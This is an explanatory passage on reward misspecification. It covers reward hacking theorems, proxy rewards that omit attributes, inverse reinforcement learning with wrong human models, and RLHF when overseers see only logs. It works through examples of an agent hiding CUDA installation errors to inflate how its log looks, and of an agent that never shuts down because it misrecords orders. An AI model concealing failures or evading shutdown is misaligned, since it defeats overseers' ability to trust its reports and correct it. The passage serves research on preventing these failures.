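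The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot cannot randomise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite MDP where the agent may use any randomised policy, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same value. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its values under the two reward functions. An agent that chooses at random between two policies at the start can reach every point on the line segment between them, so the points form a convex region. If this region has any area, it contains two points with one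 lower and further to the right than the other. Switching between those two policies raises one value and lowers the other, which makes the pair hackable. If the region has no area, all the points lie on a single line. An upward slope means that the rankings agree, and a flat or vertical line means that one reward function gives every policy the same value.

Skalse and colleagues use a mixing argument like this one for policies with memory, and a more technical proof for policies that depend only on the current state. The coin-toss argument does not require the agent to see the state, so it also covers POMDPs. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that rarely randomise, because both sets are large enough.

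With a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, however, every true reward function has some unhackable partner that ranks policies differently without valuing them all the same. The proof gradually changes the true reward function towards one that reverses part of its ranking. The partner is the reward function reached when two policies have become tied but none have swapped order. A designer would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies to find this partner. Skalse and colleagues don't settle the question for infinite sets too thin for their main theorem, but they give one example that permits an unhackable pair and one that doesn't. The policies available to an agent that reacts only to its latest observation can form such a set, because the agent has to act the same way in states that look the same.

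A proxy reward counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if the difference is tiny and training would never produce either policy. The theorem therefore means that designers have no guarantee against such reversals, but it doesn't show that optimising the proxy will cause harm. If the proxy's error is small for every reward, the fixed-error bound on regret also limits how much true reward the best proxy policy can lose.

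### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, do predict harm, but they make stronger assumptions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the agent eventually has to give up some of one attribute to gain more of another.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. No amount can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a sum of 16. If it raises revenue and engagement equally while lowering diversity and well-being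 equally, the sum climbs to 20, when all four amounts are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the other two are 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can become worse than any level the designer names, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if three things hold:

- The agent optimises the proxy completely.
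- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute can produce this.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

In the example, the floor of 0 breaks the last condition, so the loss is limited.

The model has no policies, observations or hidden states. The agent moves the world towards the feasible state that scores highest on the proxy. The theorem does not apply if the available actions offer no way to trade well-being for revenue, and it gives no threshold for how much freedom an agent needs before the damage starts. It covers only incomplete rewards that a designer writes down, but rewards that an agent infers from a person's orders can also omit a feature.

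One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. In the recommendation example, this prevents harm but also keeps the total from rising above 16, because diversity and well-being already use nearly all the resources.

The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals so that it includes the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. At the start these are revenue and engagement. When all four amounts reach 5, no attribute needs priority and the designer can stop, with a total of 20. This works if the agent reduces one attribute only to increase another, changes the amounts slowly compared with how often the designer updates the proxy, and lets the designer change its objective.

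### Sudden shifts as agents gain abilities

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reported some of the first systematic experiments on reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote proxy rewards by hand for several simulated tasks and varied the agents' network size, training time, range of actions and accuracy of observation. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Skalse and colleagues counted hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases the true reward collapsed at a certain level of capability instead of declining steadily. The agents were small by today's standards, so the capability levels at which their behaviour changed are mainly of historical interest.

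Such a jump can happen when a new capability adds a corner to the set of achievable policies. For example, a cleaning robot that cannot handle rugs has only two options, and training on the proxy makes it take all the dirt to the bin, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1. Once the robot can place rugs, the policy with the highest proxy reward is at a new corner, where the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Testing the robot before it had this ability would not have revealed the problem.

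### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable for familiar behaviour, one precaution is to keep the agent close to that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops this idea. It requires the proxy and true rewards to be correlated over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does.

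A short calculation shows why limiting the departure helps. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation, assumed positive. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy may seek out places where the error is high. But it can raise the average error by at most √χ², where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far its visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. So

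true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

With the untrained cleaning robot as the reference, the correlation is 0.42, the cosine of the 65° angle. At the edge of the triangle, χ² is 0.50 and the formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.41; the actual value is 0.47. At the rug corner, χ² is 2 and the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.19, which is lower than the true reward of anything the robot could do.

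In practice, a designer subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Developers of language models have long penalised changes in the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan instead compare the states, or the states and actions, that the two policies visit, since small changes in action can lead to very different states. With either method, the agent keeps the reference policy's faults if the penalty is strong and can exploit the proxy if it is weak.

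### Repairing the reward

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare the agent with the reference policy instead of using that policy as a limit. They train an agent on the proxy, record its behaviour and the reference policy's, and ask which recordings are better. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the cycle repeats.

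A comparison between two recordings does not determine how to correct the proxy reward. If a recording of a delivery to the bin is preferred to one involving a rug, the network could raise the reward for the bin or lower it for the rug. The method favours lowering the reward of the worse recording, and discourages any correction where the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. Without these preferences, the network tended to overvalue whatever the reference policy did, good or bad.

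The researchers tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. They treated all four as fully observable, but two hide information from the agent. The pandemic agent sees test results rather than infections, and the insulin agent uses a network with memory. A program, rather than people, made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random error. The number of comparisons per round ranged from 361 for the grid and the traffic to 6,241 for the pandemic.

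Over nine runs per task, repair did significantly better than each of four alternatives in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative did significantly better than repair on any task. Repair also outperformed a penalty for departing from the reference policy, even though the researchers had used the true reward to choose the penalty's form and strength. But they had deliberately chosen weak reference policies, which put the penalty at a disadvantage.

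After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, one method for learning a reward from scratch had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, although the true reward counted only first visits. The agent therefore stayed at a single plant.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with error-free comparisons of a particular kind, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing, though it may still fall short of the best policy. On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repair only delayed the turning point. In the tomato grid, repairing a random initial reward function did not produce near-optimal behaviour.

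Osei tried a more direct fix in the cleaning gridworld, where the gap between proxy and true reward is known exactly. The agent sees the whole grid, and rugs hide dirt only from its reward sensor. Osei compared the network that had learned to hide dirt with a second that also received a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or ending an episode still holding it. Both finished with a sensor score of 23, but the second delivered two of the four dirt patches and covered none.

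The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second network trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. Both networks were also trained and tested on a single layout.

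Osei proves that the total rise in the sensor score equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so subtracting one point per penalised event from the sensor reward gives the true reward. In the reported check, the first agent's score rises by 2, with no deliveries and two penalised events, and the second agent's rises by 3, with two deliveries and one penalised event. The first agent's reported rise seems inconsistent with its final score of 23, which is three above the starting score of 20. The repair works by supplying the missing information, but only if the designer has already identified every way to fool the sensor and can detect each one.

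## Learning the reward from a person with a wrong model

A designer who can't foresee every way to fool a sensor may prefer to let the agent learn the reward from a person. But if the agent's candidate rewards or its model of the person are wrong, more evidence can make it more confident in a false conclusion.

### Settling on the least bad candidate

Bayes' rule favours the candidates that predicted the data better than the others, even if all of them predicted it badly. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the belief still narrows to a particular set of candidates when the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a very general class of models that the belief gathers around the candidates with the lowest Kullback–Leibler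 divergence from the truth. This divergence is the logarithm of an outcome's true probability divided by the probability the candidate gives it, averaged over outcomes as they really occur, and it is zero for a candidate that matches the truth exactly.

In the earlier example, the owner wants mugs left at weekends, but the robot considers only θ = 1 (always clear) and θ = 0 (always leave). With β = 2, the robot expects an order to carry on 88% of evenings if θ = 1 and on 5% if θ = 0. The owner never makes mistakes and gives that order on five evenings in seven, or 71%. The divergence between the owner's actual behaviour and the robot's prediction is 0.10 for θ = 1 and 1.59 for θ = 0. Neither candidate is right, but θ = 1 is less wrong, so each week of orders multiplies the odds on it by about 35,000.

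The robot soon clears the mug every evening and earns a weekly reward of 5 × 4 − 2 × 6 = 8, compared with the 20 it would have earned by following orders.

With these numbers, the belief moves towards θ = 1 if the owner orders the mug cleared on more than 42% of evenings. At exactly 42%, the two candidates fit equally badly. If the orders then came at random, the belief would keep swinging between near-certainty in one candidate and near-certainty in the other. Berk gives an example of this kind of failure to converge.

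The owner gives orders regardless of what the robot does, but when an agent's actions determine what it observes, a wrong model can also lead it to avoid observations that would correct the model. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses an agent with two options and two wrong models of their rewards. In each period the agent picks a model at random, with probabilities given by its current belief, and acts as if that model were true. If each model fits well on the option it recommends, the belief settles permanently on one model, possibly the worse one. If each fits badly there, the belief never settles. The agent reliably ends up with a particular model only when that model is closer to the truth on both options.

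### Inferring what the person wants, or just obeying

Milli and colleagues use two measures to compare a robot that infers θ with one that simply obeys. Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the order. The autonomy advantage is the expected reward of the robot's action minus that of the ordered action. For the owner whose wishes differ at weekends, the advantage is (8 − 20)/7, or about −1.7 per evening.

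In a simplified version of the supervision POMDP, the robot's action does not affect the next state, so the robot only has to choose the best action for the current round. Each action has a list of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights θ.

If the robot's model is right, its advantage over a robot that always obeys can't be negative, because the optimal robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given every order so far, and obeying is always an option. The advantage is positive unless the person never errs, in which case the optimal policy is to obey every time.

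Suppose the owner always wants the mug cleared and orders with β = 2. Obeying earns 0.88 × 4 = 3.5 per evening, while a robot that has learned θ earns 4, an advantage of 0.5. If the owner is much more careless, with β = 20, only 55% of orders are right and the eventual advantage is 1.8. But the robot learns more slowly, because an order to carry multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by only 1.3 instead of 19. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. In the long run, a robot that learns the true θ follows an order only if it is the best action.

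Carey points out that the guarantee of a non-negative advantage assumes a correct belief about θ, which the robot in the weekend example never has.

### Orders that no candidate can explain

A robot controls a lamp with three settings, of brightness 0, 1 and 2, and assumes that its owner's reward is θ times the brightness. The brightest setting is best if θ is positive, and off is best if θ is negative. The owner orders the middle setting. No value of θ makes that setting better than both others, so a robot that maximises reward for its estimate of θ will not choose it, except by chance when the estimate is 0 and all three settings tie. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that such a robot never follows an order unless at least one of the reward functions it considers possible makes that order optimal.

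If the owner orders the middle setting many times in a row, the robot's best fit is θ = 0, which would mean the owner doesn't care about the light. The robot's model is missing a feature. If it also included glare, with values of 0, 0 and 1 for the three settings, a weight of 1 on brightness and −1.5 on glare would make the middle setting best.

To measure the effect of missing features, Milli and colleagues simulated a person who considered ten features, had a β of 2, and chose among ten actions in every round. They drew the weights and the features from normal distributions. The robot estimated the weights θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the orders so far most probable. Its model sometimes had fewer features than the person considered, and sometimes more.

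When the robot's model was missing features, it obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could be negative. With surplus features, it obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but its advantage stayed positive and eventually reached the maximum possible. Surplus features do little harm because the true θ is still a candidate, with zero weight on each of them. When a feature is missing, the robot treats orders that depend on it as mistakes.

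Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model. Their simulations are somewhat biased towards this advice because all the features varied independently, so the robot could easily discover that an unnecessary one didn't matter. In a real home, where bright light and glare usually come together, it would need many more orders to work out which one mattered.

A wrong β did not change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, because the robot compensated by rescaling its estimate of the weights θ, which kept the actions in the same order. This works only if every rescaled θ is also a candidate. A wrong β can change the actions of a robot that averages over a prior, because the prior favours weights of a particular size. Milli and colleagues suggest that an approximate method may therefore be safer than the theoretically optimal one.

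Maximum likelihood also favours obedience because a maximum-likelihood robot will follow the person's first order if any robot of this type would. A robot with a prior, however, can overrule an order even when some candidate reward explains it perfectly.

### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues use this property to test whether the robot is missing features. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order. For each order, it also finds the most likely θ given that order alone and checks whether the order is the best action for that θ. If the share of matches is well below one, the robot is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. In the simulations, with a trial of ten orders, this robot earned more reward than one without the test when features were missing and did as well when none were.

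The lamp robot would fail the test after a few orders for the middle setting. But the test becomes weaker as the robot considers more features. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions with the most and the least of that feature can be best, so most orders based on something else would fail the test. With nine or more features, each of ten randomly drawn actions is best for some θ, so the robot would pass the test no matter how many features it lacked.

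The owner who wants mugs left at weekends also passes the test. An order to carry fits θ = 1 and an order to leave fits θ = 0, so each order fits some value of θ, although no single value fits them all.

Carey describes an agent that passes its trial because it records the person's orders wrongly. In every round, the person chooses between a good action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. The agent records both as "a", and whenever it decides to do a, it performs a⁻. During the trial the person orders a⁺ every time, the agent records a, and its predictions look perfect. It then performs a⁻ indefinitely, so if a⁺ is shutting down, the agent never shuts down. The loss can be as large as the difference between the two actions allows.

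A larger set of reward parameters wouldn't help, because the error is in how the robot classifies actions. The owner could spot this error at once by watching the robot, but the test can't detect it because it compares the robot's predictions only with the robot's own record of the orders.

### Lowering confidence

A robot can also look for misfit while it learns, not only during a trial. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer its confidence in its interpretation along with θ. This confidence is the inverse of β. A high value means the person almost always does what is best for some θ the robot knows about, and zero means the person's behaviour looks random. They keep the length of θ fixed because otherwise doubling θ and halving the confidence would give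 the same predictions.

When no candidate θ explains what the person did, the belief shifts to low confidence for every θ. At zero confidence, all candidates predict the behaviour equally well, so the robot's belief about θ stays at its prior instead of moving towards the least bad candidate.

In one example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three features: speed, height above the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept the cup low, the robot gave the right weights a high probability, with high confidence. When a real person demonstrated keeping the cup low, less exactly, the robot still favoured the right weights but was less confident. Another demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body. Distance from the body was not one of the robot's features, and the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the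 weights, with the lowest confidence of the three cases.

A person can also correct the robot by pushing its arm as it moves. The method compares the push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about. The confidence estimate is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. If a push of 4 units would have been enough, an actual push of 4.1 gives eleven times as much confidence as one of 5. Bobu and colleagues tested this with a person who pushed the arm to keep a coffee mug upright, when the robot knew only about height above the table. With fixed confidence, the robot learned false weights for height and its path oscillated. With estimated confidence, it learned much less from the pushes and moved smoothly.

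Researchers disagree about what a robot should do when its confidence is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying something together with a person should stop and ask, while one doing a task near a person might dismiss the correction and continue. Milli and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to reach the opposite conclusion, that a robot should follow orders it can't explain. Dismissing a correction keeps the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't hold the mug upright as the person wanted.

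Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, especially when it has many candidates. For the owner whose wishes differ at weekends, a robot that also estimates β finds that the best fit is an owner who always wants the mug cleared but gives the wrong order on two evenings in seven (β = 4.4). The robot's confidence falls by about half, but the odds on θ = 1 still grow by a factor of about 70 a week, instead of 35,000, so it still clears the mug on Saturdays.

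### How far a small modelling error can go

Both methods can detect a wrong model of the person only if the misfit is large enough to notice. They will miss a model that is almost right, so it matters how wrong the reward inferred from such a model can be.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about a robot that estimates θ by maximum likelihood. The discouraging result is that for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, the squared error in θ can exceed half its largest possible value, however close the robot's model is to the person's real behaviour. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. A real person is unlikely to prefer a pressure of exactly 0.4137 to one of 0.4136, and Hong and colleagues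 consider this construction contrived.

The encouraging result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in θ everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choices and the predicted ones, averaged over the states the person visits. If it is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the average squared error in θ is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. If c is 0.01, the same divergence gives an upper bound of 2 on the average squared error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails altogether.

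They also bound the divergence for particular human biases. For a person who discounts with γ\* when the robot assumes γ̃, it is at most 2|A|Rₘₐₓ|γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)), where |A| is the number of actions and Rₘₐₓ the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this gives 7.3, so the bound shows that the error shrinks in proportion to the bias but not that it is small for a realistic bias.

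Hong and colleagues' experiments were more favourable. In gridworlds with lava, a distant goal and a nearer consolation prize, the simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often a move would go wrong. In a lunar-landing game, ten real people tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players, then gradually moved the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The estimate of the reward improved as the model did, with no sudden large errors. In every experiment, however, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad.

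*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It argues against measuring error by the distance between parameters, because doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing how policies rank, and two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in reverse. Its own measure first removes shaping and other changes that can't affect how policies rank, then rescales each reward function to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if they are opposite. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the rescaled reward functions.

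On this measure, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible if the agent has the person's discount factor even slightly wrong. Suppose the person uses γ = 0.9 and the agent assumes 0.89. Shaping calculated with 0.89 doesn't change the behaviour the agent expects, so the agent can't rule out a reward function that contains it. If the potential is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, most of the shaping still cancels under the true γ, but a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 remains for every step that ends in the kitchen. This outweighs the reward of 4 for clearing a mug, and a larger potential would leave a larger penalty.

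The same holds for errors about how actions change the world. If the agent believes that its grip fails 5% of the time, an extra reward of 100 for success and −1,900 for failure averages zero. If the grip really fails 4% of the time, the same extra reward adds an average of 20 per attempt.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can in principle do even more damage, because it is impossible to guarantee a measured reward error below 1. For example, with β = 2, an owner with only 0.01 at stake orders the mug carried 50.1% of the time if they want it cleared and 49.9% if they want it left. A tiny error in these frequencies reverses the inferred preference. This owner loses only 0.01 an evening, but the measure doesn't reflect this because it rescales all reward functions to the same length.

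A wrong β is harmless in this analysis too because it leaves the inferred ranking unchanged, consistent with the result from Milli and colleagues.

The two papers disagree mainly because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that one θ fits the data best. Skalse and Abate let the agent return any reward function that fits, including one with a huge potential in the kitchen. An agent that uses a few hand-picked features cannot represent most of these functions. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid their results, but the set must still contain the true one. Restricting the set conflicts with the advice to add features, because a larger set is less likely to exclude the true reward function but contains more wrong ones that fit the same behaviour.

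*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds even if the person is slightly mistaken about the task. It requires that a single reward function close to the true one explain their behaviour in every environment where the agent observes them. An agent using the learned reward then performs about as well in new environments as the person would, apart from error due to limited data. The guarantee does not cover people who never vary their choices.

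*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that limits how well an algorithm can learn the model of the person along with the reward. If the algorithm learns both from the same data and prefers the simplest combination, some useless solutions will always fit. For example, an owner who leaves every mug may want them left, or may want them cleared and always do the opposite. Better models from other sources seem to help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large reward errors that shrank as the models improved.

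### A person whose moves carry a message

A robot can misread a person who is trying to communicate even when it has the right candidates and the right β. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, play starts with one block stacked on another. The person adds a block, then the robot adds the last one. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block earns −1.

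Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the low shape. The robot assumes that the person ignores it, so it expects a block at the side every time from someone building the low shape, and half the time from someone building the tall one. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape is therefore

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

After the person places a block at the side, the robot places its own block there only if its belief that the person wants the low shape is above one half, which requires b > 1/3. Suppose b is 0.25 and the person wants the low shape. If the person places a block at the side, the belief rises only to 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places a block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Assuming a more rational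 person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes a person who never errs.

The ceiling is higher if the other shape has more good first moves. With five equally good ones instead of two, a move that was the only good one for the low shape would raise b to 5b/(1 + 4b), and the threshold would fall to 1/6. If both shapes had the same good moves, the robot would learn nothing from the move.

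In Lazarski and Fisac's remedy, the robot imagines a person who chooses moves for their effect on the literal robot described above, with some randomness in that robot's responses. With b = 0.25 and a moderate amount of randomness, the literal robot would answer a side block with another side block 40% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The imagined person can then expect these rewards:

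| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Placing a block at the side is now better only for someone who wants the low shape, and placing it on top is better only for someone who wants the tall one. Lazarski and Fisac call a robot that interprets moves this way pragmatic. It treats a side block as a sign of the low shape. If the person reliably picks the better move, the robot's belief in the shape they want goes to 1 whatever b was, and it builds that shape.

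Without randomness in the imagined robot, someone who wants the low shape would expect 0 from either move and someone who wants the tall shape would expect 2 from either, so the robot would learn nothing from the person's choice. With only a little randomness, the moves differ slightly in expected value, and the robot can detect the difference only if the person is extremely reliable. In the case shown in the table, a side block raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 0.25 to 0.86 if the person's β is 0.2, but only to 0.40 if β is 1.

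Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in the limit of perfectly rational players, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies under two conditions. Each goal must have its own signalling moves, which are not best for any other goal, and signalling must not reduce the reward the pair can reach. The block game meets both conditions, since starting the tall shape from the top is as good as starting it from the side. Their method doesn't apply when a single move is the best signal for several goals. They check the result on the block game, without human partners.

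People may not choose moves as signals at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know. Suppose that a quarter of people want the low shape, in line with the robot's b of 0.25. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the robot | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person signals | 75% | 100% |

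The pragmatic robot does worst with a person who ignores it, because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side and get the low one. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a person who signals, and the literal robot is the best partner for one who doesn't. A person who signals to a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it. So a literal robot with a signalling person never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a person who ignores it.

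The test used data from 60 people who moved through grids in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for what a learner gained from watching. A robot then guessed which of the eight possible reward functions was correct. In line with the proof, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant.

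Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differ in how much they signal, which hurts the pragmatic robot more. Letting the robot estimate how much each person signals made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still lead to worse guesses about the reward.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, however accurate its model is. In the block game, the literal robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does, so the quarter of people who want the low shape can never get it. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who knows the convention can get either shape. We can't tell from the grid data how quickly people would learn such a convention, because the participants never saw how these robots responded to their moves.

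## Learning the reward from feedback when the person sees only part

A person who judges an agent's work often sees only part of it. An AI assistant may read twenty web pages and return a summary, or run hundreds of commands and leave a short log. If the agent learns its reward from the person's judgements as though the person had seen everything, the learned reward favours work that looks good to the person, whether or not it is good.

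### What the agent learns from a partial view

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. In its simplest version, a person repeatedly compares two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent then learns to maximise that function.

Call a complete sequence of states a run, and let G(x) be the return of run x, meaning the sum of its discounted rewards. A noisily rational person who sees runs x and y in full prefers x with probability

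1 / (1 + exp(−[G(x) − G(y)]/β))

With β = 2, for example, someone who picks x over y 73% of the time must value x more than y by 2. Enough comparisons therefore reveal every difference in return, which is all the agent needs to find the best policy.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a person who sees only part of each run, such as a log, while the agent sees everything. From the log o, the person forms a belief about what happened. The belief matrix B has a row for every possible log and a column for every possible run. Its entry B(x | o) is the probability the person gives to run x after seeing log o. The person values the log at its expected return under this belief:

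(B·G)(o) = Σₓ B(x | o) G(x)

The person's choices now depend on these expected returns, but the algorithm still assumes that they depend on G. If each run always produces the same log, o(x), the algorithm infers

G_obs(x) = (B·G)(o(x))

apart from a constant. Let J(π) be a policy's average true return and J_obs(π) its average G_obs. Training selects the policy with the highest J_obs, so it maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the algorithm would infer G_obs even from unlimited data. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, has the same problem.

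The problem would disappear if the person knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. They would still overrate some runs and underrate others, but the errors would cancel on average, so J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each run, the person's overestimate is G_obs − G if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The underestimate is G − G_obs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging these over the runs that a policy produces gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

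- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. The person overrates it by more, and it looks better.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. The person underrates it by less, but it earns less true reward. An example is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

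Suppose that π_obs looks best but isn't, and that π* is best but doesn't look it. Then π_obs must show at least one of the two failures. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimate minus the average underestimate is the gap between appearance and truth:

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

This gap is larger for π_obs, which has the higher J_obs and the lower J. Subtracting the equation for π* from the one for π_obs therefore gives

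[E⁺(π_obs) − E⁺(π*)] + [E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has a lower E⁻ and a lower J, which is overjustification.

The theorem requires each run to produce a fixed log, and it doesn't quantify how much true reward the agent loses. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, since training favours whatever scores higher. A misleading policy also isn't always bad. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the person may mistake the agent's action for a more rewarding one, so the action looks better than it is. It is still the best choice, because attempts at the more rewarding action often go wrong.

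### Hiding an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The person sees only the log. Installing the drivers has a reward of 1, installing CUDA has a reward of 10, and a failed attempt to install CUDA has a reward of −5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off, in which case the log still shows a success but doesn't show a failure. The person dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure has a reward of −5 − r, where r is the extra penalty for hiding it.

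Suppose the log mentions only the drivers. Either the agent stopped there, or it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. Let h be the probability that the person gives to a hidden failure. If the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1, the agent's options after installing the drivers compare as follows:

| Plan | True average return | How it looks if h = 0.5 | How it looks if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
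| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Logging errors is truly best, but at h = 0.5 hiding them looks better.

The two ways of installing CUDA look different only when the installation fails. A logged failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and the person sees it. After a hidden failure, the person values the log at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

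Hiding errors scores higher if this is above −4, which means that h < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, it scores higher unless the person is at least 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. With r = 20, that limit falls to 20%. The threshold doesn't depend on the chance that the installation succeeds.

If the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its failures, then whenever the log mentions only the drivers, the CUDA installation has failed. A person who knew this would have h = 1, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. It benefits only because the person's suspicion doesn't match its policy.

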